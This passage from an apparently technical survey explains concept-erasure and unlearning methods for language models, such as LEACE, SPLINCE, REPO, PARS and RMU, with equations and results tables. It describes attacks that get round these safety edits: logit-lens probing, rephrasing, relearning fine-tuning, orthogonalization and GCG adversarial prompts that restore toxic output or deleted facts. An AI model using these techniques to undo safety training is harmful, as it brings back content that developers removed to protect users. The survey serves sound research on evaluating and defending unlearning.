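The fraction is the score of the best least-squares classifier, and LEACE subtracts it along the line between the class means. In the example, the covariance over both classes together is $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, because the distance between the means adds 1 to the variance of $x_1$. With $u$ along $(1, 0)$, the fraction is $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, so LEACE maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0.5x_2,\, x_2)$. The expected squared change is $\mathbb{E}(x_1 - 0.5x_2)^2 = 2 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$, compared with 2 for setting $x_1$ to 0. The change is smaller because LEACE replaces $x_1$ with its best linear prediction from $x_2$. If the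 classes are normal, no classifier can now separate them, since $x_2$ has the same distribution in both.

Removing a "steering vector", the difference between a model's average hidden states with and without a concept, deletes $x_1$. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this common practice is equivalent to LEACE when the hidden states have mean zero and identity covariance. Otherwise it still prevents linear classifiers from reading the concept, but changes the hidden states more than necessary.

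On BERT's vectors for short biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that only LEACE brought gender prediction down to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it needs only means and covariances. It lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer does not keep it out of the next, because later layers can rebuild it from what remains. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit the erasure maps one layer at a time, because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive. They fit the map for the first layer, apply it, run the edited states through that layer, and then fit the next map.

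They scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models, fitting the maps on about 4 million tokens and measuring next-token loss on another 4 million. One control erases the same number of randomly chosen directions. Another, spectral attribute removal (SAL), also keeps a linear classifier from reading the concept but uses orthogonal projections. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

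| Loss in bits per byte | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. The comparison with SAL is convincing, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models, including both in the table, had a higher loss than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should do better than that, so some of the loss probably reflects general damage to the model. The random control does not rule this out,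 because it matches the number of directions erased but not how far the edit moves the hidden states.

LEACE also made the hidden states at some layers grow until the computation failed, because its projections are oblique and can lengthen a vector. The fix was to blend the LEACE matrix with SAL's until the total variance returned to its original level. Any blend of two matrices that satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ also satisfies it, so the guarantee still holds.

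Part of speech matters for almost every word, but a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of one novelist has a far narrower target. Belrose and colleagues also call for tests on much narrower concepts.

### Equal means with different spreads

Suppose a hidden state has a single coordinate $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 in both of two equally likely classes, but with variance 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. The class means are equal, so the label is linearly guarded, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns a weight of zero. But guessing the second class whenever $|x| > 1.57$, and the first class otherwise, is right about 74% of the time.

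A linear rule can still do better than chance on a guarded representation. For example, guessing the second class whenever $x > 1.57$ is right 62% of the time. Training on a convex loss never finds this rule, because the loss from its mistakes outweighs the gain. A tester who uses the best threshold may therefore measure accuracy slightly above chance after perfect linear erasure. *Null It Out* defined guarding by accuracy, and the later definition by loss makes the exact theorem possible.

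In practice, nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of what linear ones no longer can. After the 35 rounds of INLP that brought the linear classifier on GloVe to 49.3%, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. It scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. Linear probes on new photographs averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, because the erased covariance is an estimate from a finite sample. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

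Erasers that protect against one kind of nonlinear classifier have not generalized well to others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop all nonlinear classifiers without severely damaging the hidden states, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the states could hold the label in encrypted form.

### Leakage within groups

Classes with equal means over a whole dataset can also have different means within parts of it. *Null It Out* warned that gender could be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among nurses. Its remedy was to train each round's classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession. The BERT experiment shows a related effect. Before erasure, the profession classifier's hit rate differed between men and women by 0.198 on average. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose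 and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased vectors.

He and colleagues prove that some of this leakage is unavoidable. Suppose the erased states should still support a task, such as diagnosing a disease, and the label to hide is associated with it. Let $q$ be the share of people with the disease, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares who have the hidden label among those with and without the disease, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the two groups' average hidden states after erasure. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariances between hidden state and hidden label inside each group. If the label is guarded overall, then

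$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

If the label and the disease are associated and the average state still differs between sick and healthy, the right side is nonzero. At least one of the covariances on the left must then also be nonzero, so a linear probe can read the label within the corresponding group.

For instance, suppose half the patients are sick, and 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have a chest tube. If a linear score averages 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy, with or without a tube, then patients with a tube average 0.8 and the others 0.2. To make these averages equal while keeping the gap of 1 between sick and healthy patients in each group, an eraser has to lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.6 compared with others who have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then tell from the score who is likely to have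 a tube.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis. After LEACE, an attacker with only the embeddings detected chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so a standard audit would have found no leak. An attacker who also knew the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Erasure also reduced a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

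Adding a second condition to LEACE might avoid the damage to the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) requires $P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$, which leaves the covariance between the hidden state and the task label $Y$ unchanged. Later papers call this method SPLINCE. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the task label has covariance $(1, 1)$ with the hidden state. LEACE changes this to $(0.5, 1)$. SPLINCE keeps it at $(1, 1)$ by mapping $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, but raises the expected squared change to the hidden state from 1.75 to 2.

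Both maps retain only $x_2$, so a linear classifier trained afresh on either output, without regularization, makes the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove this for all projections that delete the same directions. SPLINCE can therefore help when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. They tested this at the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts about professions, by measuring how strongly a word's stereotyped or actual gender pushed the model toward "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, one unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For factual gender, as in "waitress", the multipliers were 15.71, 12.14 and 24.27. SPLINCE leaves the covariance unchanged, but it still changed the model's behavior, raising the factual multiplier above the original in Llama 2 7B and lowering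 it from 19.02 to 13.43 in Llama 3 8B. The method also sometimes fails at middle layers, where most unlearning methods intervene.

The result of He and colleagues also applies to SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the task signal by design, so it has to leave the hidden label readable within at least one group. He and colleagues' own variant, TC-LEACE, erases only the covariances $c_0$ and $c_1$ and does not hide the label overall. On the X-rays, the linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis recovered to 0.865, while the informed attacker's score stayed about the same, at 0.767. Much of the remaining leak is nonlinear, which neither method is designed to stop. On the face photographs, TC-LEACE helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

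The numbers come from image models, but the theorem applies to any vectors. In unlearning, a developer may want to erase dangerous virology and keep ordinary biology. Because these labels are strongly associated, erasing the virology across all text either damages the biology or leaves dangerous passages recognizable among the biology passages.

### From a map on activations to a loss on weights

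The erasure described so far is an extra step in the computation. A company that hosts the model can run this step on every request, but someone who downloads the weights can skip it and use the original model. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a developer can merge the eraser into the weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $B$ and the eraser then multiplies by $P$, the developer can store $PB$, plus a constant shift, which leaves no extra step to skip. This changes one matrix at each place where the eraser acts. The layers before it still compute the concept, because they haven't been trained to stop.

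To change those layers as well, the developer needs a loss that measures how far the hidden states are from guardedness. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score a concept by how much the loss of the best probe improves on that of the best constant predictor. A score of zero means that the probe gains nothing. For a linear probe with squared error and a single label, the standard least-squares formula gives

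$$m = \Sigma_{ZX}\,\Sigma_{XX}^{+}\,\Sigma_{XZ}$$

In the two-coordinate example, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, $m = 1/1.75 \approx 0.57$, so a linear probe explains 57% of the label's variance. After LEACE, $m = 0$. The score $m$ is differentiable, and Pont and Garth use it to train a transformation placed on top of frozen hidden states. An unlearning method would instead compute $m$ directly from the model's hidden states, use it as the forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$, and backpropagate its gradient to the model's weights.

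The score is uninformative when a batch has fewer examples than the hidden state has coordinates, so the developer needs large batches or running averages, which must be kept up to date as training changes the hidden states. Penalizing the squared entries of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ avoids the matrix inverse, but training can lower this penalty by shrinking the hidden states. Halving every hidden state cuts the penalty to a quarter, yet a probe can still read the label as well as before.

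The label also affects what training removes. If the label is an author's genre and the loss covers all authors, training hides the genres of authors in the retain set too, so the developer has to compute the loss over forgotten authors only. If the label marks text as hazardous or harmless, guardedness prevents a linear classifier from identifying the hazardous passages but may leave the model's knowledge of their content intact.

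Unlike a fixed eraser, training can satisfy $m = 0$ by moving the label information from the means into the variances, as in the example with variances 1 and 9. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based training would do this. The usual precaution is to replace the linear probe with a nonlinear one and keep retraining it as the model changes.

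## Training the model against a probe

A developer who trains a model against a probe can either fix the probe in advance or retrain it as the model changes. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) uses a fixed probe, the logit lens, and applies its losses to the lens's output at middle layers.

### Losses on the logit lens

Patil and colleagues deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, an openly available language model from 2021. They picked facts with one-token answers that GPT-J could recall, 587 from the CounterFact dataset and 454 from zsRE. They changed the weights with two existing editing methods. ROME rewrites a matrix in the MLP block of layer 6, and MEMIT spreads the change over layers 5 to 7. The usual loss for such a deletion trains the model to give an empty answer, here the word "dummy".

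They counted a fact as recoverable if the answer appeared among 20 candidates. Their reasoning was that an attacker may get several tries at a password, and that a person who wants their address deleted would not accept a short list of guesses that still contains it. They tried three ways of producing the candidates:

- Take the most probable tokens under the logit lens at several layers.
- Take the tokens whose lens probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer often appears in the middle layers and vanishes before the output.
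- Rephrase the question and sample the model's answers, which requires no access to hidden states.

With ROME and the "dummy" loss, each of the two lens attacks recovered more than a third of the CounterFact answers. Patil and colleagues therefore wrote two losses that cover a set $L$ of layers. Let $D^{(\ell)}$ be the lens's probability distribution over the vocabulary at layer $\ell$. The margin loss pushes the answer out of the $k$ most probable tokens, where $D^{(\ell)}_k$ is the $k$-th highest probability and $m$ is a small margin:

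$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \max\big(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_k + m\big)$$

The entropy loss flattens the whole distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

Suppose the deleted answer is "Spain", and at some layer the lens gives it a probability of 0.30 and the tenth most probable token 0.02. With $k = 10$ and $m = 0.01$, the layer's term in the margin loss is 0.29. This term falls to zero once the probability of "Spain" drops to 0.01. The entropy loss keeps falling until every token in the vocabulary is equally probable.

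| Answers recovered from CounterFact, in % | ROME: top tokens | ROME: largest changes | ROME: rephrasing | MEMIT: top tokens | MEMIT: largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| Lower the answer's output probability | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 46.2 |
| Margin loss | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 38.3 |
| Entropy loss | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 34.2 | 39.0 |

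The margin loss works against the lens attack it copies but much less well against the other one. It keeps the answer's rank low at the layers it covers, but the answer's probability can still change more between two layers than that of most tokens. The entropy loss leaves token probabilities little room to change between layers, which probably explains why it also stopped the second attack when Patil and colleagues used it with ROME. It helped much less with MEMIT. They note that MEMIT also did less damage to neighboring facts, so its edits may have been weaker.

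Neither loss reduced the success of rephrasing, because both act on the hidden states for one wording of the question. Patil and colleagues then added paraphrases to the training loss, which blocked an attack that used exactly those paraphrases but not attacks that used others. Stronger edits lowered the success rate of rephrasing, but accuracy on neighboring facts fell by 27.8 points.

The fixed probe has another weakness, which these attacks could not expose because they all use the model's output or its output matrix. The matrix does not adapt during training, so a model can satisfy both losses by moving the answer into directions that barely affect the logits, where a probe trained afterward could still find it. To prevent this, the probe has to be trained continually as the model changes.

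### A game between the model and a classifier

The standard method for this comes from domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data unlike its training data. Suppose a developer has labeled movie reviews and wants to sort unlabeled book reviews into positive and negative. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) proposed learning hidden states that show whether a review is positive but not whether it is about a movie or a book. A rule learned on the movie reviews should then also work on the book reviews.

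Their network has three parts. A feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$ computes the hidden state, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$ predicts the sentiment from it, and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$ predicts the domain. With $\mathcal{L}_y$ and $\mathcal{L}_d$ as the two prediction losses, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = \mathcal{L}_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

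Training looks for a saddle point, where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ minimize $E$ while $\theta_d$ maximizes it. Maximizing $E$ over $\theta_d$ means making the domain classifier as accurate as possible. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\Big)$$

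Ordinary training would add the two gradients in the last update. Because of the minus sign, this update changes the features so that the domain classifier does worse, while the classifier's own update makes it better.

Deep learning software is built to lower one loss for all weights, so Ganin and colleagues added a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer copies its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the backward pass. This lets the developer add $\lambda\mathcal{L}_d$ to the loss and train everything with ordinary gradient descent. Their combined formula subtracts this term even with the layer in place, which would reverse its updates to both the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The formula needs a plus sign to match the three updates above.

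Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, with $h = 1$ for a book review, and the classifier gives the probability $\sigma(uh)$ that the review is about a book, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $u = 2$. The probability is 0.88 and the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. The gradient of the loss is about $-0.12$ with respect to $u$ and $-0.24$ with respect to $h$. Gradient descent raises $u$, which makes the classifier more confident. Without the reversal layer, it would also raise $h$ and make the review easier to recognize as a book review. The layer flips the gradient with respect to $h$ to $+0.24$, so descent lowers $h$ toward the values for movie reviews.

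In the earlier paper on the method, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ instead. This scales only the gradient passed back to the features, so the classifier still learns at its full rate when $\lambda$ is small.

If the two domains are equally common and the classifier could compute any function, its lowest possible loss would be

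$$\min_{\theta_d} \mathcal{L}_d = H(d \mid h) = \ln 2 - I(d; h)$$

where $d$ is the domain and $I(d;h)$ is the information that the hidden state carries about it. Raising this minimum is the same as removing information, and it reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when the hidden state reveals nothing about the domain. For a classifier that can only compute a weighted sum, the loss reaches that level as soon as the two domains have the same average hidden state, which is linear guardedness. Practical classifiers lie between these cases.

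The equation assumes that the classifier is optimal at every step, but in practice the classifier lags behind the model. The model can then push $h$ past the values of the movie reviews until the classifier is confidently wrong. The classifier's loss rises above $\ln 2$, but the hidden state still separates the domains with the signs reversed, and the classifier can learn the new rule a few steps later. The loss can therefore be high during training while the information is still present. Ganin and colleagues measure the remaining difference between domains by training a separate classifier on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. From its error rate $\epsilon$, they compute $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the new classifier does no better than chance and 1.6 when it errs 10% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that a newly trained classifier can often recover information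 that adversarial training had seemed to remove.

The method's theoretical guarantee also requires a domain classifier that can compute every function the label predictor can. The equivalent in unlearning would be a probe at least as powerful as the part of the model that uses the hidden state, which is everything after the probed layer. For a middle layer, this includes a dozen or more transformer layers, which can compute far more than a small classifier can.

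### From images to toxic text

SURE (2025), a method by Sepahvand and three colleagues, applied the game to unlearning in image classifiers. It is unrelated to the method of the same name that protects unlearned models against rounding. The probe compares the images to be forgotten with held-out images, and training removes the features that set the forgotten ones apart. An image classifier has one hidden state to clean per image, whereas a language model has one per token, and the unwanted content may be in only a few of them.

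Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, adapted the approach to toxic text and called their version REPO. They used 24,576 prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences, each with two continuations. The benign continuation is what the model writes by default. The toxic one was generated with PPLM, which steered the model's writing using a toxicity probe. Because the two continuations share a prompt, they differ mostly in toxicity and less in topic.

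The first half of the loss protects benign behavior. For each benign sequence $s_r$ (the prompt plus the benign continuation), it compares the edited model's next-token distribution $\pi_\theta^t$ with the original model's, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^t$, at every token $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^t(s_r)\,\|\,\pi_\theta^t(s_r)\big)\Big]$$

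KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The second half uses a discriminator, a network with two layers that takes one token's hidden state and outputs the probability $q_t$ that the token comes from a toxic sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_t \mathrm{BCE}\big(q_t(s), d(s)\big)\Big]$$

The label $d(s)$ is 1 for a toxic sequence and 0 for a benign one. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is $-\ln q_t$ in the first case and $-\ln(1 - q_t)$ in the second. The full game is

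$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}, \qquad \min_{\theta_d}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$$

and a gradient reversal layer turns it into ordinary training. The discriminator reads the output of the last transformer block. The next-token scores are a linear function of that vector. If the hidden states along a toxic continuation look like those along the benign one, the model should therefore continue as it would after benign text. The tokens of the prompt have identical hidden states in both sequences, because a language model only reads backward, so the discriminator can only learn from the continuations.

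Sepahvand and colleagues measured toxicity with the Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, REPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's average score from 0.513 to 0.206 and Gemma 2B's from 0.486 to 0.215. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and is the basis for NPO, lowered the scores to 0.224 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.244 for Gemma 2B. NPO lowered them to 0.230 and 0.439. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after.

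REPO also had the lowest toxicity of the three after every attack they tried, though part of that lead existed before the attacks. The table gives the average score before and after each attack, with the rise in parentheses.

| Attack, scored on RealToxicityPrompts | REPO | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium: fine-tuning on 10 toxic examples | 0.206 → 0.294 (+0.088) | 0.230 → 0.377 (+0.147) | 0.224 → 0.357 (+0.133) |
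| GPT-2 Medium: orthogonalization | 0.206 → 0.308 (+0.102) | 0.230 → 0.335 (+0.105) | 0.224 → 0.315 (+0.091) |
| GPT-2 Medium: enhanced GCG | 0.206 → 0.208 (+0.002) | 0.230 → 0.347 (+0.117) | 0.224 → 0.660 (+0.436) |
| Gemma 2B: fine-tuning on 10 toxic examples | 0.215 → 0.257 (+0.042) | 0.439 → 0.461 (+0.022) | 0.244 → 0.304 (+0.060) |

Orthogonalization computes the average shift that unlearning caused in the hidden states and removes that direction while the model runs. On GPT-2 Medium, REPO resisted this attack no better than NPO or DPO, and its final toxicity score was barely below DPO's. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the scores by similar amounts on prompts from REPO's own dataset (0.053 for REPO, 0.059 for NPO and 0.056 for DPO). On RealToxicityPrompts, the same fine-tuning restored about 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium, compared with 52% for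 NPO and 46% for DPO.

The methods differ most clearly under enhanced GCG, which searches for an adversarial prompt that makes the unlearned model's hidden states resemble the original model's. REPO's toxicity score hardly changed, while DPO's rose above the original model's. On Gemma, the increase in score is a weaker measure of NPO's robustness, because NPO had removed so little toxicity that an attack had little to restore.

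Sepahvand and colleagues also varied the discriminator on GPT-2 Small:

| GPT-2 Small | Toxicity, REPO's own toxic prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.281 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Linear discriminator | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| Two-layer discriminator | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The linear discriminator accounts for about 85% of the toxicity reduction on RealToxicityPrompts. The second layer adds the rest with almost no extra computation, since it has only 16 hidden units. These figures concern the text the model writes, so measuring how much of the toxicity signal each version left in the hidden states would require training a new probe on them.

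In another test, Sepahvand and colleagues gave the discriminator averages over segments of several tokens instead of single tokens. In the one example prompt they show, training with single tokens changed the hidden states mostly at the toxic words and in the later layers, while training with segments spread the change to neighboring words. This spread is consistent with the design, because averaging a toxic word with its neighbors sends the same correction to all of them. They also say that segments worsened the balance between forgetting and general performance, but they give no numbers.

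They also trained GPT-2 Small with an objective in the style of SURE. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only to 0.375, and perplexity rose to 34.0. REPO differs from that objective in both its retain term and its per-token pairs, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes to the difference in results.

REPO trains against one discriminator at the last block and mostly changes the later layers, so earlier layers may still encode toxicity much as they did before. Sepahvand and colleagues argue that the method would also work for memorized data or dangerous skills, because it needs only a binary label on hidden states. With facts, however, hiding the label can leave the knowledge intact, as it could with linear erasure.

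### Probes that try to write out the content

PARS, short for probe-adversarial representation suppression, replaces the two-way label with the content itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues built it after their generative probes had recovered answers from the hidden states of models whose outputs no longer gave them. Each probe $\phi^{(\ell)}$ is again an output matrix for one layer $\ell$, but its prediction loss covers every token of the forget text and not just the answers. Let $\mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi)$ be the sum of these losses over a chosen set $L_p$ of layers, and let $\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi)$ be the best probes for the current model. The full objective is

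$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

The forget term is NPO and the retain term is ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The last term rewards the model when even the best probes predict the forget text badly.

The model's gradient can be computed with the probes held fixed, even though the best probes depend on the model's weights. The probes already minimize $\mathcal{L}_p$, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it. This gives the same update as a gradient reversal layer.

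The reward also has an upper limit when the probes are optimal. A probe whose weights are all zero gives every token the same probability, so the lowest achievable loss can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 per token for Llama 2. When the probes lag behind the model, their loss can exceed this limit. Part of the reward then comes from the model changing faster than the probes adapt, and new probes may still be able to extract the knowledge.

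Reisizadeh and colleagues probed layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama 2 7B on MUSE News. PARS took about two hours longer than NPO on each benchmark. They also tested recovery by fine-tuning the unlearned models for 75 steps on part of the forget set:

| Lower means less recalled | TOFU answers | TOFU after relearning | News passages | News passages after relearning | News questions | News questions after relearning |
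|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | – | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

The strongest result is on verbatim news passages, where relearning restored much less after PARS than after the other methods. Compared with SAM, the method built to resist relearning, PARS gave scores after relearning that were 35% lower for passages and 10% lower for questions. The paper's introduction gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which do not follow from its tables.

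On TOFU, PARS scored lower than NPO before relearning and level with it afterwards. The 75 steps of fine-tuning raised PARS's score by 7.4 points and NPO's by 1.8, which removed the advantage from training against the probes. The introduction also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage when an attacker samples 64 answers per question. In the tables, however, the forgetting score is 13.0, and the leakage score falls by 13%, from 84.3 to 73.7. NPO reaches 75.9. Repeated sampling therefore finds the right answer to most questions under either method, although some of these answers may be easy to guess.

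On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues applied a membership test that scores each token by how many standard deviations its log-probability lies from the average over the vocabulary, then uses the lowest 40% of scores in a text. The original model scored $-1.8$, the other unlearned models between $-3.1$ and $-6.3$, and PARS $-104.6$. The researchers treat lower as better, but a model that had never read about the invented authors would still predict ordinary grammar in sentences about them, so it would probably not score this low. An outsider could use a score so far from all the others to identify which text the developer had removed.

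The loss encourages this because it penalizes the probes' ability to predict each token of the forget text, including words like "the". The news scores show something similar. PARS scores lower than a model that never saw the articles on verbatim passages (0.9 versus about 21) but higher on questions (40.1 versus 33).

PARS also changed what the probes produced. After NPO, a probe could still find the answer to the question about Paul O'Grady's stag party, but after PARS, a probe at layer 28 wrote "2 Silicon Valley techies". PARS trained on layer 28 and three other layers, using probes of the same form, so this example is a check on whether the optimization worked. The relearning results are stronger evidence because the loss did not include them. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not apply PARS to WMDP, where the knowledge comes from the model's ordinary training data and has had far longer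 to spread through the weights.

### Fixed directions at many layers

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, returned to fixed probes for toxicity and placed them at many depths. They trained a logistic regression at each of several layers of the original model to recognize toxic text from the last token's hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions that these probes learned changed from layer to layer. Most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so one direction cannot describe toxicity throughout the network. Their forget term, with $w_i$ as the probe's weight vector at layer $i$ and $h_i(x)$ as the hidden state of toxic text $x$, is

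$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i \in I}\big(h_i(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2\Big]$$

The term reaches zero when the hidden states of toxic text are orthogonal to the probe's direction at every chosen layer. The square makes the gradient largest where the alignment is strongest. In the main experiments, $I$ contains nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. In tests on Llama, changing one or two layers left toxicity near its starting level, while changing three or more reduced it more on average. The choice of layers mattered almost as much as the number.

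This loss is not designed to achieve guardedness. Suppose benign text has an average score of $-3$ along $w_i$ and toxic text has $+3$. Training moves the toxic average to 0, and the retain term keeps the benign average near $-3$. A linear classifier with a threshold at $-1.5$ can still separate the two classes. Hiding the label would require moving the toxic average to the benign average instead of to 0. Because the directions stay fixed during training, the model could also encode toxicity along other directions.

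Atil and colleagues combined the results into one score, which multiplies one minus the toxicity rate by MMLU accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Their method raised the score from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.32 to 0.34 for Mistral 7B, from 0.43 to 0.45 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.32 to 0.35 for Olmo 3 7B. RMU left the score unchanged or slightly lower in all four models. The loss rose in the early layers of Llama and the late layers of Olmo, and it went above 80 in some late layers of Qwen, so the toxic states stayed far from orthogonal in places. Atil and colleagues did not test whether toxicity returns under an attack.

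They use a different objective, a variant of RMU, for dangerous knowledge. They argue that dangerous knowledge and toxicity need different treatment because models store them differently. Earlier work found that factual recall depends on particular token positions, such as the subject and the last token, and on particular ranges of layers. Instruction tuning leaves these locations largely unchanged. Toxicity depends more on the later MLP blocks, and its direction changes with depth. Research on DPO also showed that the vectors that promote toxicity remain in the weights after training, while small changes spread across the network lead the model to bypass them.

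Their evidence is that an RMU-style loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the probe directions. This shows that a loss designed for knowledge can fail on toxicity, but they did not try the probe-direction loss on dangerous knowledge, so they tested only half of the comparison behind their claim. A simpler reason to expect a difference is that text is either toxic or not, so a developer can give it a two-way label and train against that. No single direction shows whether a given fact from a body of knowledge is present, so a probe must be able to produce the answers before training can measure how much of that knowledge is left.

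## Pushing hidden states toward random, noisy or orthogonal targets

Training against a probe removes only what the probe can detect. Another family of methods uses no probe and instead runs hazardous text through the model, training its hidden states at some layer toward a target unrelated to the text, such as a random vector. The later layers then receive little information that they could use to produce an answer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) calls the best-known methods of this kind representation misdirection.

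### RMU and its results

Li and colleagues first trained hidden states toward the novice direction. In further tests, they found that the direction mattered little and that the gain came from increasing the norm of the hidden states. Replacing the novice direction with a random vector of the same norm worked equally well, and this version became RMU.

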